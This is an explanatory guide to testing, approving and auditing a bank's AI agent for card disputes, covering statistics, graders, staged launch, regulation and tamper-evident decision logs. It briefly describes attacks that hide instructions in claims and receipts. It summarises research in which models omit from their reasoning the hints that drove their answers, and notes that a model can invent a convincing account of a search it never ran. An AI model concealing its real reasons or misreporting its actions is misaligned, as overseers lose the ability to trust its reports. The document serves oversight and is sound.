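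The smallest test also rejects many good agents. An agent that wrongly refuses only 0.02% of claims, a fifth of the limit, has a 55% chance of getting through 2,995 claims without a wrongful refusal. If the bank tests 10,000 claims and allows up to four wrongful refusals, the same agent has a 95% chance of passing, and a bad agent is no more likely to pass than in the smaller test. An executive who expects the agent to be good therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

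To apply this criterion, experts need to decide only the claims that the agent proposes to refuse, since any wrongful refusal will be among them. That would be about 600 of the 2,995 claims. If two experts each spent ten minutes on every one, they would need 200 hours in total. The bank should also mix in some claims that the agent refunded, so that the experts cannot infer the agent's answer from being given a file.

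Tests cannot prove that an error never happens. If the agent correctly passes to a person all 300 test claims that show signs of vulnerability, by the rule of three it could still miss up to 1% of such claims. The bank can refuse to launch after a single miss, but the executive should not assume from a test with no misses that the agent will never miss one.

The limits for customer groups need even more evidence. Customers over 70 make 1,000 claims a month, so the bank would need three months of their claims to reach 2,995. If customers who ask for large-print letters make 100 a month, the bank would need two and a half years of their claims. It can look for older claims in its archive, or have the agent only draft decisions for these groups until the bank has enough evidence.

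### Choosing the test claims

All these figures depend on the test claims being a random sample of the claims the agent will handle. Suppose the agent makes errors in 0.5% of simple claims and 15% of theft claims. If theft accounts for a tenth of real claims but only 2% of the test, the measured error rate is 0.8%, but the true rate is nearly 2%.

Old files can also contain the answer. The file on a payment disputed last year may include a refund entry, or a letter in which the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld the customer's complaint. An agent that reads either one will score well without assessing the evidence. The bank has to rebuild each file as it stood on the day the claim arrived, which takes more work than copying the archive.

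When the agent fails a test claim about a hotel deposit, engineers may in good faith add an instruction about hotel deposits, and the next version passes. The agent may be better, but that claim no longer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The bank should keep the final test claims where neither its engineers nor the provider can read them, and include some claims too recent to have been in the underlying model's training data.

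Repeated attempts weaken the test, even with fresh claims each time. If ten versions each have an error rate exactly at the 0.1% limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will process 2,995 claims without an error. Somebody should record every attempt, including the failures, so that the executive knows whether she is looking at the first version or the tenth.

Errors also come in clusters. If a criminal steals card details from one shop, the bank may receive dozens of almost identical claims, and the agent will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. With clusters of ten and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 2,995 claims provide about as much information as 810 independent ones. A test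 with no errors would then show only that the error rate is below about 0.4%.

Random samples are of little use for testing the agent against fraudsters, who look for wording that works and then repeat it. The bank needs people to attack the agent deliberately, for example by hiding instructions in claims and attached receipts. Even if 400 hostile messages all fail, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who keeps adapting.

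### Running the same claim more than once

An agent may handle the same claim differently on a second run, so one correct answer does not show that it will be correct every time. If it has a 90% chance of success on each run, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Similarly, within a single run, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without a mistake 82% of the time, although a real agent sometimes corrects an early mistake.

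The standard measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks and had less than a 25% chance of completing a retail task on all eight attempts. Models have improved greatly since, but researchers still use the measure.

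To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts the c successes and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which proposes a method for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Of the 45 possible groups of eight runs, only one contains no failure, so the formula gives 2.2%. *AgentWorld* treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience, which is too pessimistic. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula gives 20% for nine successes and 100% for ten, and the results average 17% over many tasks of this kind. It is a poor guide to a single task.

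A bank also shouldn't calculate pass^k from the average success rate. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that multiplying the single-run rate by itself works only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't. An agent with a 90% average has a pass^8 of about 43% if it has the same 90% chance of success on every run of every claim, but 90% if it always succeeds on nine claims in ten and always fails on the rest.

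Both agents would make about 1,000 errors in a month of 10,000 claims, but the bank would have to look for them differently. It could catch many of the erratic agent's errors by running each claim three times and sending any disagreement to a person. The consistent agent would give the same wrong answer three times, so the bank would find its errors only by comparing its answers with the experts'. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, some runs or none.

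The same paper compares settings with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose the provider offers a new model and the bank runs 1,000 claims several times on both the old and new versions. Twelve claims that the old version always got right now sometimes fail, and three that sometimes failed are now always right. The share of consistently correct claims has fallen by less than one percentage point, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. The bank should therefore read those 12 claims before it accepts the update.

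*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for too often reporting a success rate from a single run or not saying how many runs they used. Its own experiments ran each of 500 tasks ten times. A bank should ask its provider for the agent's success rate and the number of runs behind it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent an agent is in its steps and its use of computing and money, as well as in its outcomes. Steps that vary between runs make compliance harder to audit. For the disputes agent, this variation matters mainly if some runs skip the device records, since the criteria leave the order of most other steps open.

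*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies these ideas to the bank's sector. It recommends that firms set minimum results before testing and repeat each test, with more runs where results vary or mistakes matter more. Reports should give the frequency and severity of errors, the prohibited actions the agent attempted, and how long it took to return to a safe state after a failure. The profile keeps the measures separate, so a firm cannot offset a poor result on rule-breaking with a good one on task success.

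Repeated runs cannot replace a large sample. Running 300 claims ten times produces 3,000 results, but they still come from 300 customers. If none of those customers had a stolen phone, the bank still doesn't know how the agent handles stolen-phone claims.

### Letting another AI model do the marking

The bank also has to check whether the records support the reasons the agent gives in its letters. People can read a few hundred letters, but reading thousands takes weeks, so many firms use a second AI model as a grader. It reads the claim, the records and the letter, and flags any letter that appears wrong.

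The grader makes mistakes too, so the share of letters it flags is not the error rate. Suppose it flags 3% of letters. Experts have already marked a separate set, which showed that the grader catches 90% of real errors but also flags 2% of good letters. If x is the true error rate, then

0.9x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.03

so x = 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1%. In a test of 3,000 letters, the grader would flag 90, of which about 31 would be real errors and 59 false alarms. It would miss another three. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

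The corrected figure depends heavily on the grader's error rates. If the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of good letters, the true rate is 1.7%, and the agent fails its 1% limit on this criterion. If it wrongly flags 2.5%, the true rate is 0.6%, and the agent passes. To measure the false-alarm rate within half a point, experts would have to check about 3,000 good letters by hand, which is the work the grader was supposed to save them.

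The bank will do better to use the grader as a filter. People read all 90 flagged letters to decide which are errors, and a random sample of the others to check for errors the grader missed. For wrongful refusals, where the limit is ten times stricter, experts should decide the claims themselves.

A 90% catch rate is also an average, so the grader may catch every wrong amount and still miss every letter that treats a correct passcode as proof of consent. This is most likely when the grader and the agent use the same underlying model, because the assumption that misled one can mislead the other. Epoch AI also found that models rated their own output above better human work. Adding a second grader helps little if it misses mostly the same errors. Two graders that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but close to 10% if they largely overlap. The bank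 should choose a grader from a different provider, plant known mistakes of each important kind, and report the catch rate for each kind.

### Running beside the staff, then launching in stages

In a shadow run, the agent decides live claims but cannot act on its decisions. The disputes staff decide the same claims without seeing the agent's answers, and customers receive only the staff's decisions. One month provides 10,000 current claims, with missing records, odd phrasing and new kinds of fraud that an archive may not contain.

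Staff decisions are sometimes wrong, so the agent can't be graded against them alone. If clerks get 3% of claims wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 400 claims in the month. A senior adjudicator has to settle those, and the clerk will be wrong in about three-quarters of them. The clerks and the agent will also agree on a wrong answer in about three claims. That number could be much higher if the same misleading evidence leads both to the same mistake, as with the customer whose usual phone a thief had hijacked. To apply the wrongful-refusal limit properly, experts therefore have to review all the roughly 2,000 refusals that the agent proposes, which would take two of them about 670 hours in total.

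A shadow run also doesn't test anything that depends on the agent acting. Customers never receive the agent's letters, so nobody learns whether customers understand them. The run also doesn't test what happens in the payment system when the agent sends the same credit twice because the first confirmation was slow.

The bank can find such faults at a lower cost if it launches in stages. An illustrative plan is:

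| Stage | Claims a month | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 10,000 | Decides, but takes no action |
| Supervised start | 500 | Refunds and refuses only after approval |
| Partial launch | 2,500 | Refunds without approval; refuses after approval |
| Full launch | All claims the approval covers | The same |

The bank should choose the 500 claims at random. If managers hand over the easy ones first, the agent will appear to get worse as soon as it receives the rest. A stage of 500 claims can reveal a large fault, but it is too small to confirm that the agent meets the limit. If the agent wrongly refused 0.5% of claims, five times the limit, there would still be about an 8% chance that the bank saw no wrongful refusals that month. Each stage therefore needs its own conditions for moving on, and the bank has to keep enough clerks to take the work back.

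### Independent validation

Independent validation means having the agent tested and challenged by people who did not build it and do not gain from its launch. Its builders have spent months trying to make it work, and some may receive a bonus when it launches.

US bank regulators have described this kind of check in detail since 2011, when the guidance SR 11-7 set out how banks should control the risks of their financial models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

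SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get changes made. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. At the example bank, an auditor who has never worked with language models would lack the expertise. The disputes manager would lack independence if her bonus depended on the launch. A junior analyst could have both but would lack standing if the head of the project could ignore his report.

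Validators examine a model's design as well as its results. For some models they can check the theory behind the equations, but SR 26-2 says other methods, such as comparison with another model, may be more practical. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Validation also includes monitoring the model once it is in use.

Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, SR 26-2 suggests telling the people affected about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Its discussion of testing mentions "out-of-sample" data (cases the developers did not use) and "out-of-time" data (cases from a different period). Both protect against the leaks described earlier.

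A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data, but under SR 26-2, sound practice still includes validation by the bank's own staff or by outsiders. The provider's tests can inform that validation but not replace it. Under the guidance, the rigour of a review also matters more than the reviewers' reporting lines, so a small bank without a validation department can hire an outside expert.

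These principles suit the disputes agent well, but SR 26-2 does not apply to it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind it. At a large US bank, SR 26-2 would cover a statistical fraud-risk score but not the agent that reads the score and pays the refund.

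The example bank is British, so the PRA supervises it. The PRA's own model risk principles, in force since 2024, also call for independent validation, but they formally apply only to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital.

### What US banks are left with

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. KPMG explains that they will criticize banks whose poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law. For AI agents, the footnote adds only that a bank's own risk management should determine the appropriate controls.

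The American Bankers Association welcomed the change because it left room for responsible innovation. Even *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a critical opinion column in American Banker, concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

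The column criticizes the regulators for removing a framework without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, and notes that Congress's audit office had found SR 11-7 to be a rule in substance. It also warns about networks of agents, in which one agent's faulty output becomes the next one's input and no validator is responsible for the whole chain. A second column, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks have the same obligation to deal with the risks despite the omission.

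*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. According to unnamed sources, the regulators asked whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, among other questions.

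The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A group of attorneys general wants Congress to reverse the federal agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

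The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the government's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, and does not mean machines that surpass people. The OCC assesses risk by the consequences of failure, the authority a bank delegates and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls, including more independent validation, than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

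The OCC's framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The framework treats some of the older model risk principles as instructive, but lets a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the circumstances of use, including how often a supplier changes the model.

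More guidance may follow. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would "in the near future" ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have published that request by early December. They have also proposed new guidance on suppliers and, on 13 November, extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

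The defenders are right that the old guidance fitted agents badly. A validator cannot check the theory behind a language model the way she would a credit formula, and a review before first use soon goes out of date if the provider keeps changing the model. But every type of model needs independent challenge from people with expertise and influence. A bank that dropped that challenge because of a footnote would have little to show an examiner after a failure.

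### The sign-off document

If the accountable executive approves the agent, her signature should cover a particular version, doing particular work, for a limited time. The OCC's framework suggests documenting what an agent is and is not designed to do, and the circumstances that may require human review or suspension.

The disputes agent's sign-off might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and each "up to" is a 95% upper limit.

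| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved work | Card disputes of up to £500 from customers aged 70 or under; refunds without approval, refusals after a reviewer's approval |
| Version | The model, instructions and tool settings used in the test |
| Evidence | One-month shadow run; 400 hostile messages; all earlier test attempts listed |
| Wrongful refusals proposed | 3 in 9,000 claims, so up to 0.09% |
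| Wrong refunds | 4 in 1,000 checked, so up to 0.9% |
| Missing evidence or unsupported reasons | 3 in 1,000 checked, so up to 0.8% |
| Signs of vulnerability | All 300 cases passed to a person; up to 1% could be missed |
| Actions outside permissions | None attempted |
| Not yet shown | Customers over 70: no wrongful refusals in 1,000 claims, so up to 0.3%; the agent only drafts for them |
| Known weaknesses | Unreliable when a claim covers several payments; not tested against customers' own AI agents |
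| Conditions | Claims covering several payments go to a clerk; launch in stages |
| Validator's opinion | Approve with these limits, but run a second shadow month first |
| Executive's response | Second month declined; the staged launch will provide further evidence |
| Expiry | In six months, or immediately if the model, instructions, tools or types of claim change |

The approval excludes customers over 70, so it is narrower than the project team wanted. The agent wrongly refused none of these customers' 1,000 claims, but that is too few claims to show that it meets the 0.1% limit for them. Some of the team will find it odd to exclude the group with the best result. The executive can tell them that the agent may well be safe for these customers, and that two more months of shadow running on their claims would probably show whether it is.

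She should base her sign-off on the upper limit, because three wrongful refusals in 9,000 claims could come from an agent that makes nearly eight in a typical month. She should also read the three claims herself. If all three involved stolen phones, the bank has a specific fault to fix before launch, which she could not have found from the rate alone.

The validator should write his opinion before he knows what she wants to do, and the project team should not edit it before she reads it. She may overrule him, as she does here on the second shadow month, but she has to give a reason that will still make sense if the agent fails, and "the launch date was fixed" would not. If the sign-off only repeated the provider's test results, her position would be much like that of TSB's former chief information officer.

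An expiry date works only if the bank enforces it. The bank can set the agent's login to the payment system to stop working after six months, so somebody must renew the approval to keep the agent running. It can also have the software check the model version before each claim and send the claim to a clerk if the version differs from the approved one. This check would have kept the faulty weekend update from refusing any claims, if the supplier reported the version accurately.

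## Keeping a decision trail that others can check

The disputes agent's approval covers one version, for particular work, until a set date. If a customer complains a year later, somebody has to show that the approved version handled her claim and stayed within its permissions. A decision record stores the inputs, versions, actions, approvals and outcome of one decision. A decision trail links the records from the approval of the agent's use to the outcome of a single case.

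### What a decision record must hold

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report on US brokerage firms, warns that complicated, multi-step agent tasks can make outcomes hard to trace. If the bank keeps only the claim and the final letter, an investigator may see that a refusal was wrong but not which step caused it. Each item in the record should therefore answer a question that somebody is likely to ask later:

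| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The claim and other inputs, as the agent received them | What did the agent have in front of it? |
| Versions of the model, instructions and refund policy | Was this the agent the executive approved, and which rules applied that day? |
| Each tool call and its reply, including failures | Did the agent check the evidence, and did every search work? |
| Permissions in force | What could the agent have done? |
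| Human approvals, with the files the reviewer opened | Did a person really consider the case? |
| The message sent | What did the bank tell the customer? |
| The outcome, with any later correction | Did she get the right money in the end? |

The bank has to store the inputs that reached the model, because a link to the customer's account does not preserve them. The account may change before anyone reviews the decision, for example if the customer moves house or replaces her phone. Software also often shortens long files before passing them to a model. If it cuts 400 transactions to the latest 100, the bank's database may contain an earlier payment to the same shop that the agent never received.

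The software that carries the agent's requests to other systems should write the log, not the agent, because a language model can generate a convincing account of a search that never took place. The bank must also keep the text of each numbered version cited in the log, since a reference to "refund policy 12" doesn't help an investigator who can't read that policy.

### The record of one refused refund

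Suppose a customer disputes a £180 payment to an online electronics shop, but this time the evidence suggests that she made it. The complete record might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | D-48213, received 17 November 2026, 10:02. "I don't recognise this payment." £180, made on 12 November |
| Approval relied on | Sign-off 7, valid until 2 May 2027 |
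| Scope check | One payment, under £500, customer aged 46: within the sign-off |
| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions 31, refund policy 12, tool settings 9: all match the sign-off |
| Permissions | Read payment, device and delivery records and 90 days of card transactions; credit up to £500; prepare refusals |
| 10:03:05, payment record | Correct passcode; payment accurately recorded; no technical fault |
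| 10:03:09, device record | Phone on the account since October 2023; owner's fingerprint unlocked the app four minutes before the payment |
| 10:03:14, card transactions | 112 payments returned, including three earlier ones to the same shop, none disputed |
| 10:03:20, delivery record | No reply after five seconds |
| 10:03:27, delivery record | Second attempt: courier delivered the parcel to her home on 14 November |
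| Signs of vulnerability | None found in the claim or the account notes |
| Proposal, 10:03:41 | Refuse, under policy rules 4.1 and 4.3; the model's written reasoning stored separately |
| Human approval | Reviewer 14 opened the payment, device and delivery records, took nine minutes and approved at 11:32. Reason: "Her own phone, her fingerprint, goods delivered to her" |
| Message | Full text of the letter, sent at 11:33 to the address on file, with instructions for challenging the decision |
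| Outcome | No refund. She asked for another review on 24 November; a second reviewer upheld the refusal on 26 November |

The failed search at 10:03:20 belongs in the record even though the second attempt worked. If the agent had stopped there and taken the failed search to mean that no parcel was missing, an investigator would need that entry to find the mistake. The bank adds the later review as a new entry and leaves the original outcome in place, so nobody can make the first decision look better than it was.

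The sign-off number links this claim to the records from before launch. Sign-off 7 is linked to the test results, the validator's opinion, the version of the acceptance criteria that the agent had to meet, and the chief operating officer's written decision to give the agent this task. The criteria are linked to the legal review.

The links must also work in the other direction, from a model version to the claims it handled. After the faulty weekend update, the bank needed a list of every claim the new model had handled. A database search produces that list in seconds if each record includes the model version. Otherwise, the bank would have had to guess from dates and might have missed some of the 300 customers it had wrongly refused.

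### Why the bank cannot just run the claim again

A rerun may give a different result even if the bank restores the old model and the customer's files as they were. The bank can often turn off the randomness in how the software chooses words, but some variation remains. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent an open model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. The computers group requests differently depending on how busy they are, which changes the order of some additions. Because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change the total, and this occasionally changes which word the model chooses.

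Even if the agent refuses the claim again, the investigator learns only that it tends to refuse such claims. She still needs the record to find out what it did on 17 November.

### Can anyone rely on the model's own explanation?

Many models generate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its answer. An investigator may be too quick to treat it as the cause of the decision because it reads like a person working through a problem.

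*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits faithfulness into three conditions. When an agent refuses a refund, its written reasoning must be enough to determine the refusal, it must contain everything in the claim that affected the refusal, and changing it must change the result. Reasoning that fails the last condition may be a rationalisation, where the model went straight from the claim to the refusal and the stated reasons fit the decision but didn't affect it.

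In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought leave out things that influenced their answers. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with one. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and data in the question's file that appeared to give the answer away. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

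Across six kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%. Claude's explanations averaged about 2,060 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) when they left out the hint and about 1,440 when they mentioned it. The length and care of an explanation therefore don't show that it is complete.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

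Those models are now old, but researchers still find large gaps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 12 newer and older models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, a misleading hint led a model to the wrong answer. In 55.4% of these, the model's thinking diverged from its answer to the user, typically because only the thinking mentioned the hint. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so a bank cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another, and perhaps not to an update of the same model either.

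A model's reasoning may be more faithful on tasks it finds hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in a model's reasoning to see whether they carry through to what follows, and links the reasoning's influence to the difficulty of the task. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. One likely explanation is that their hints let the model skip the hard work.

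None of this gives the bank much reassurance, because most card disputes are probably easy for a current model, and the agent may have settled on a refusal before it generated any reasons. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that models often keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

The bank should still keep the chain of thought if the provider supplies it (some supply only a summary). *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of the same problem, notes earlier evidence that internal reasoning may be more faithful than what the user sees. If the chain of thought for a refused claim mentions the customer's pharmacy purchases, the bank has good grounds to reopen the case. The purchases may have influenced the refusal even if the chain of thought doesn't mention them.

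### What the bank can honestly give as the reason

When a customer asks why the bank refused her, she may be asking what justifies the refusal or what caused the agent to propose it. The bank can properly answer the question about justification. The payment came from her own phone, her fingerprint had unlocked the app, and the courier delivered the goods to her home. Under the bank's policy, which a lawyer has checked against the Regulations, those facts together show that she consented. She can dispute each fact, and a court can check each one against the records.

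A reviewer looked at the same facts and approved the refusal, so the bank can also name a person who adopted those reasons. There is evidence that people are no better than models at explaining themselves. In a study described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. The reviewer's note may be no more accurate about his own thinking, but he can answer questions about it, reconsider when he hears new facts, and face consequences if he never opened the files.

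The bank can say much less about what caused the agent's proposal. It should not write "the agent refused your claim because of your phone" based on a chain of thought. If the approved version of the agent is still available, the bank can run the stored claim again with one fact changed. If the agent refuses in all 20 runs with the original record, but in only one of 20 when the record is changed so that the phone first appeared the day before, the phone clearly matters. If it also refuses in all 20 runs with the pharmacy purchases removed, they probably made little difference, though 20 runs could miss an effect that shows up in as many as one run in seven.

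EU law already points towards this kind of test. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. The bank's customers in Dublin could ask for the same kind of explanation if the agent's part in a refusal amounts to an automated decision.

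In court, the bank's witness can truthfully describe what the agent received, what it proposed, what the reviewer opened and which rule the bank applied. If counsel asks what went on inside the model, the witness would have to say that the bank does not know, but could then give the results of the reruns.

### What the law requires

No single law requires everything in the sample record, and several of the best-known requirements do not apply to this bank. FINRA comes closest to describing the record's contents, but it only says what monitoring "may include". Ruppert also says that FINRA's observations on agents create no new requirements. The EU AI Act imposes duties only for high-risk systems, and the disputes agent probably isn't one. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026.

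| Source | What it asks for | Does it bind the example bank? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | Probably not; applies from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | As above |
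| FINRA's 2026 report | Firms may store prompts and outputs, and track which model version they used and when | No; US brokerage firms, and only as a suggestion |
| US securities rule 17a-4 | Brokers keep many business records for three or six years, in a form that nobody can alter or with a full history of changes | No; US brokers and dealers |
| DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' digital resilience | Firms decide which events to log and for how long, and protect the logs from tampering | Only through an EU subsidiary, for example in Ireland |
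| FCA complaints rules | The firm keeps a record of each complaint and how it dealt with it, usually for at least three years | Yes |
| UK GDPR | The firm holds only the personal data it needs, for no longer than it needs them | Yes |

The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping these logs, which is too short for a card dispute. A customer can report an unauthorised payment up to 13 months after the debit, and generally has six years to sue over a refund that the bank wrongly withheld. Under the Act, financial institutions must also keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

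The US rule covers messages that a broker sends in the course of its business, which would include letters its AI agent sends to clients. It is less clear whether every internal prompt counts as a business record. A cautious broker will keep the prompts that led to any decision about a client, since it would need them to explain the letter about that decision.

### When a customer asks the bank to delete the record

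Three months after the refusal, the customer asks the bank to erase everything it holds about the dispute. The UK GDPR gives her a right to erasure, except where the bank needs the data for a legal claim. She could still sue, and without the record neither side could show what happened. So the bank can keep the record, provided it tells her why and lets only complaints staff open it.

Keeping the 112 card transactions is harder to justify. Only four of them, the disputed payment and the three earlier ones, concerned the electronics shop. The rest show where she buys her medicine and how often she goes to the pub. If the bank deletes them, it can no longer prove what information the agent had, but keeping them means holding a detailed picture of her life for years because of a £180 claim.

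The best solution is to give the agent less information. The transaction tool could return only the customer's payments to the disputed shop, with a note of whether £180 is unusual for her. The bank would not have to store her other transactions in the record, and they could not turn up in a letter. Changing the tool would invalidate the current sign-off, so the bank would have to test whether the agent still decides as accurately with less information.

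For what the agent does read, the bank needs dates for deletion. An illustrative schedule is:

| Record | How long the bank keeps it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, complete | Six and a half years | She has six years to sue, and may serve the claim on the bank some months after issuing it |
| Refunds, complete | One year | The bank may need them to trace a fault |
| Refunds, basic facts only | Six and a half years | She may say that the amount was wrong |
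| Anything connected with an open complaint, court case or investigation | Until it ends, if that is later | Somebody may need it as evidence |

The last row can override a customer's erasure request when that is in her own interest. If she complains that the agent held her pharmacy purchases against her, the list of transactions is her evidence. The bank should lock the list until the complaint is closed and then return to the schedule.

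### Making alterations visible

Anyone who can edit the log can alter it after a complaint to make the bank's conduct look better. An engineer might change "model 4.3" to "model 4.2", or the recorded length of a review from 20 seconds to nine minutes. The bank can limit edit access, but the people who maintain the log need it, so the bank also needs a way to detect changes.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and that changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash of its own contents together with the hash of the entry before it. If eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ the previous hash and H the hash function, then

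hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

In a toy version, each hash is the last three digits of the previous hash times 7 plus the amount in the new entry. Starting from 0, refunds of £180, £90 and £60 give hashes of 180, 350 and 510. If somebody later changes the £180 to £120, that entry's hash and every later one change, giving 120, 930 and 570.

With this toy example, someone could easily find other amounts that also end in 510. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it infeasible to find a second set of entries with the same hash.

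The engineer could still recalculate the whole chain after his edit, and the log would look unaltered. So every night the bank sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor or a timestamping company. To check the log, the auditor recalculates the chain from the first entry and compares the result with the hash she holds. In the toy example, she holds 510, and an altered log gives 570. The real hash is 32 bytes and contains no readable customer data.

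If the bank lodges a hash only at midnight, it cannot detect a 3 p.m. edit to an entry from that morning. Lodging one every hour would shorten the time in which someone could change an entry undetected.

The bank will eventually erase the customer's transactions, and if they were part of an entry in the chain, erasing them would look like tampering. The bank can instead keep them in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain, so that the chain can still be verified after the data are gone. Someone could work out a short item such as "£180" by hashing every likely amount, so the software attaches a long random number to each item before hashing it. The bank deletes that number along with the data.

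### Finding what the log never received

A hash chain protects the entries that reach the log, whether or not they are true. If the logging service stops for two minutes and the agent pays four refunds in that time, the chain will still be intact, but the refunds will be missing from it. The bank can find them only by comparing the log with systems that keep their own records.

For one month, the comparison might give these illustrative figures:

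| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Claims received through the app and by phone | 10,000 |
| Credits that the payment system made for the agent | 7,912 |
| Refunds in the decision records | 7,908 |
| Refusal letters in the mailing system | 1,930 |
| Claims passed to staff | 150 |

Four credits have no decision record, so nobody can show why the bank paid them. The credits, refusals and cases passed to staff add up to 9,992, eight fewer than the number of claims. The bank would have missed this gap if it had checked only the payments. Those eight customers have received neither money nor an answer, and the legal deadline for some of their refunds may already have passed.

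Totals can also match by accident, for example if one refund went out twice and another never left, so the bank should match individual claim numbers and amounts. It can prevent most of the gaps by having the payment system reject any credit without the number of a stored decision record. Refunds will then stop whenever the log is down, and the bank will have to send urgent claims to staff.

### Storage, and a test of whether the records work

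Records of this kind take up little space. If each of the 10,000 monthly cases takes 20 steps, and each step produces 10 KB of text, the total is

10,000 × 20 × 10 KB = 2,000,000 KB, or 2 GB a month

Keeping all of it for six and a half years would take the bank 156 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Careless design can multiply that figure. At each new step, an agent's software usually resends the model everything from the earlier steps. If the log stores all of that every time, the first step takes 10 KB, the second 20 KB and the twentieth 200 KB. A case then takes 2.1 MB and a month takes 21 GB. The bank can avoid this by storing each piece once and referring back to it. Photographs of receipts would add more, but the cost of storage still wouldn't justify failing to keep records.

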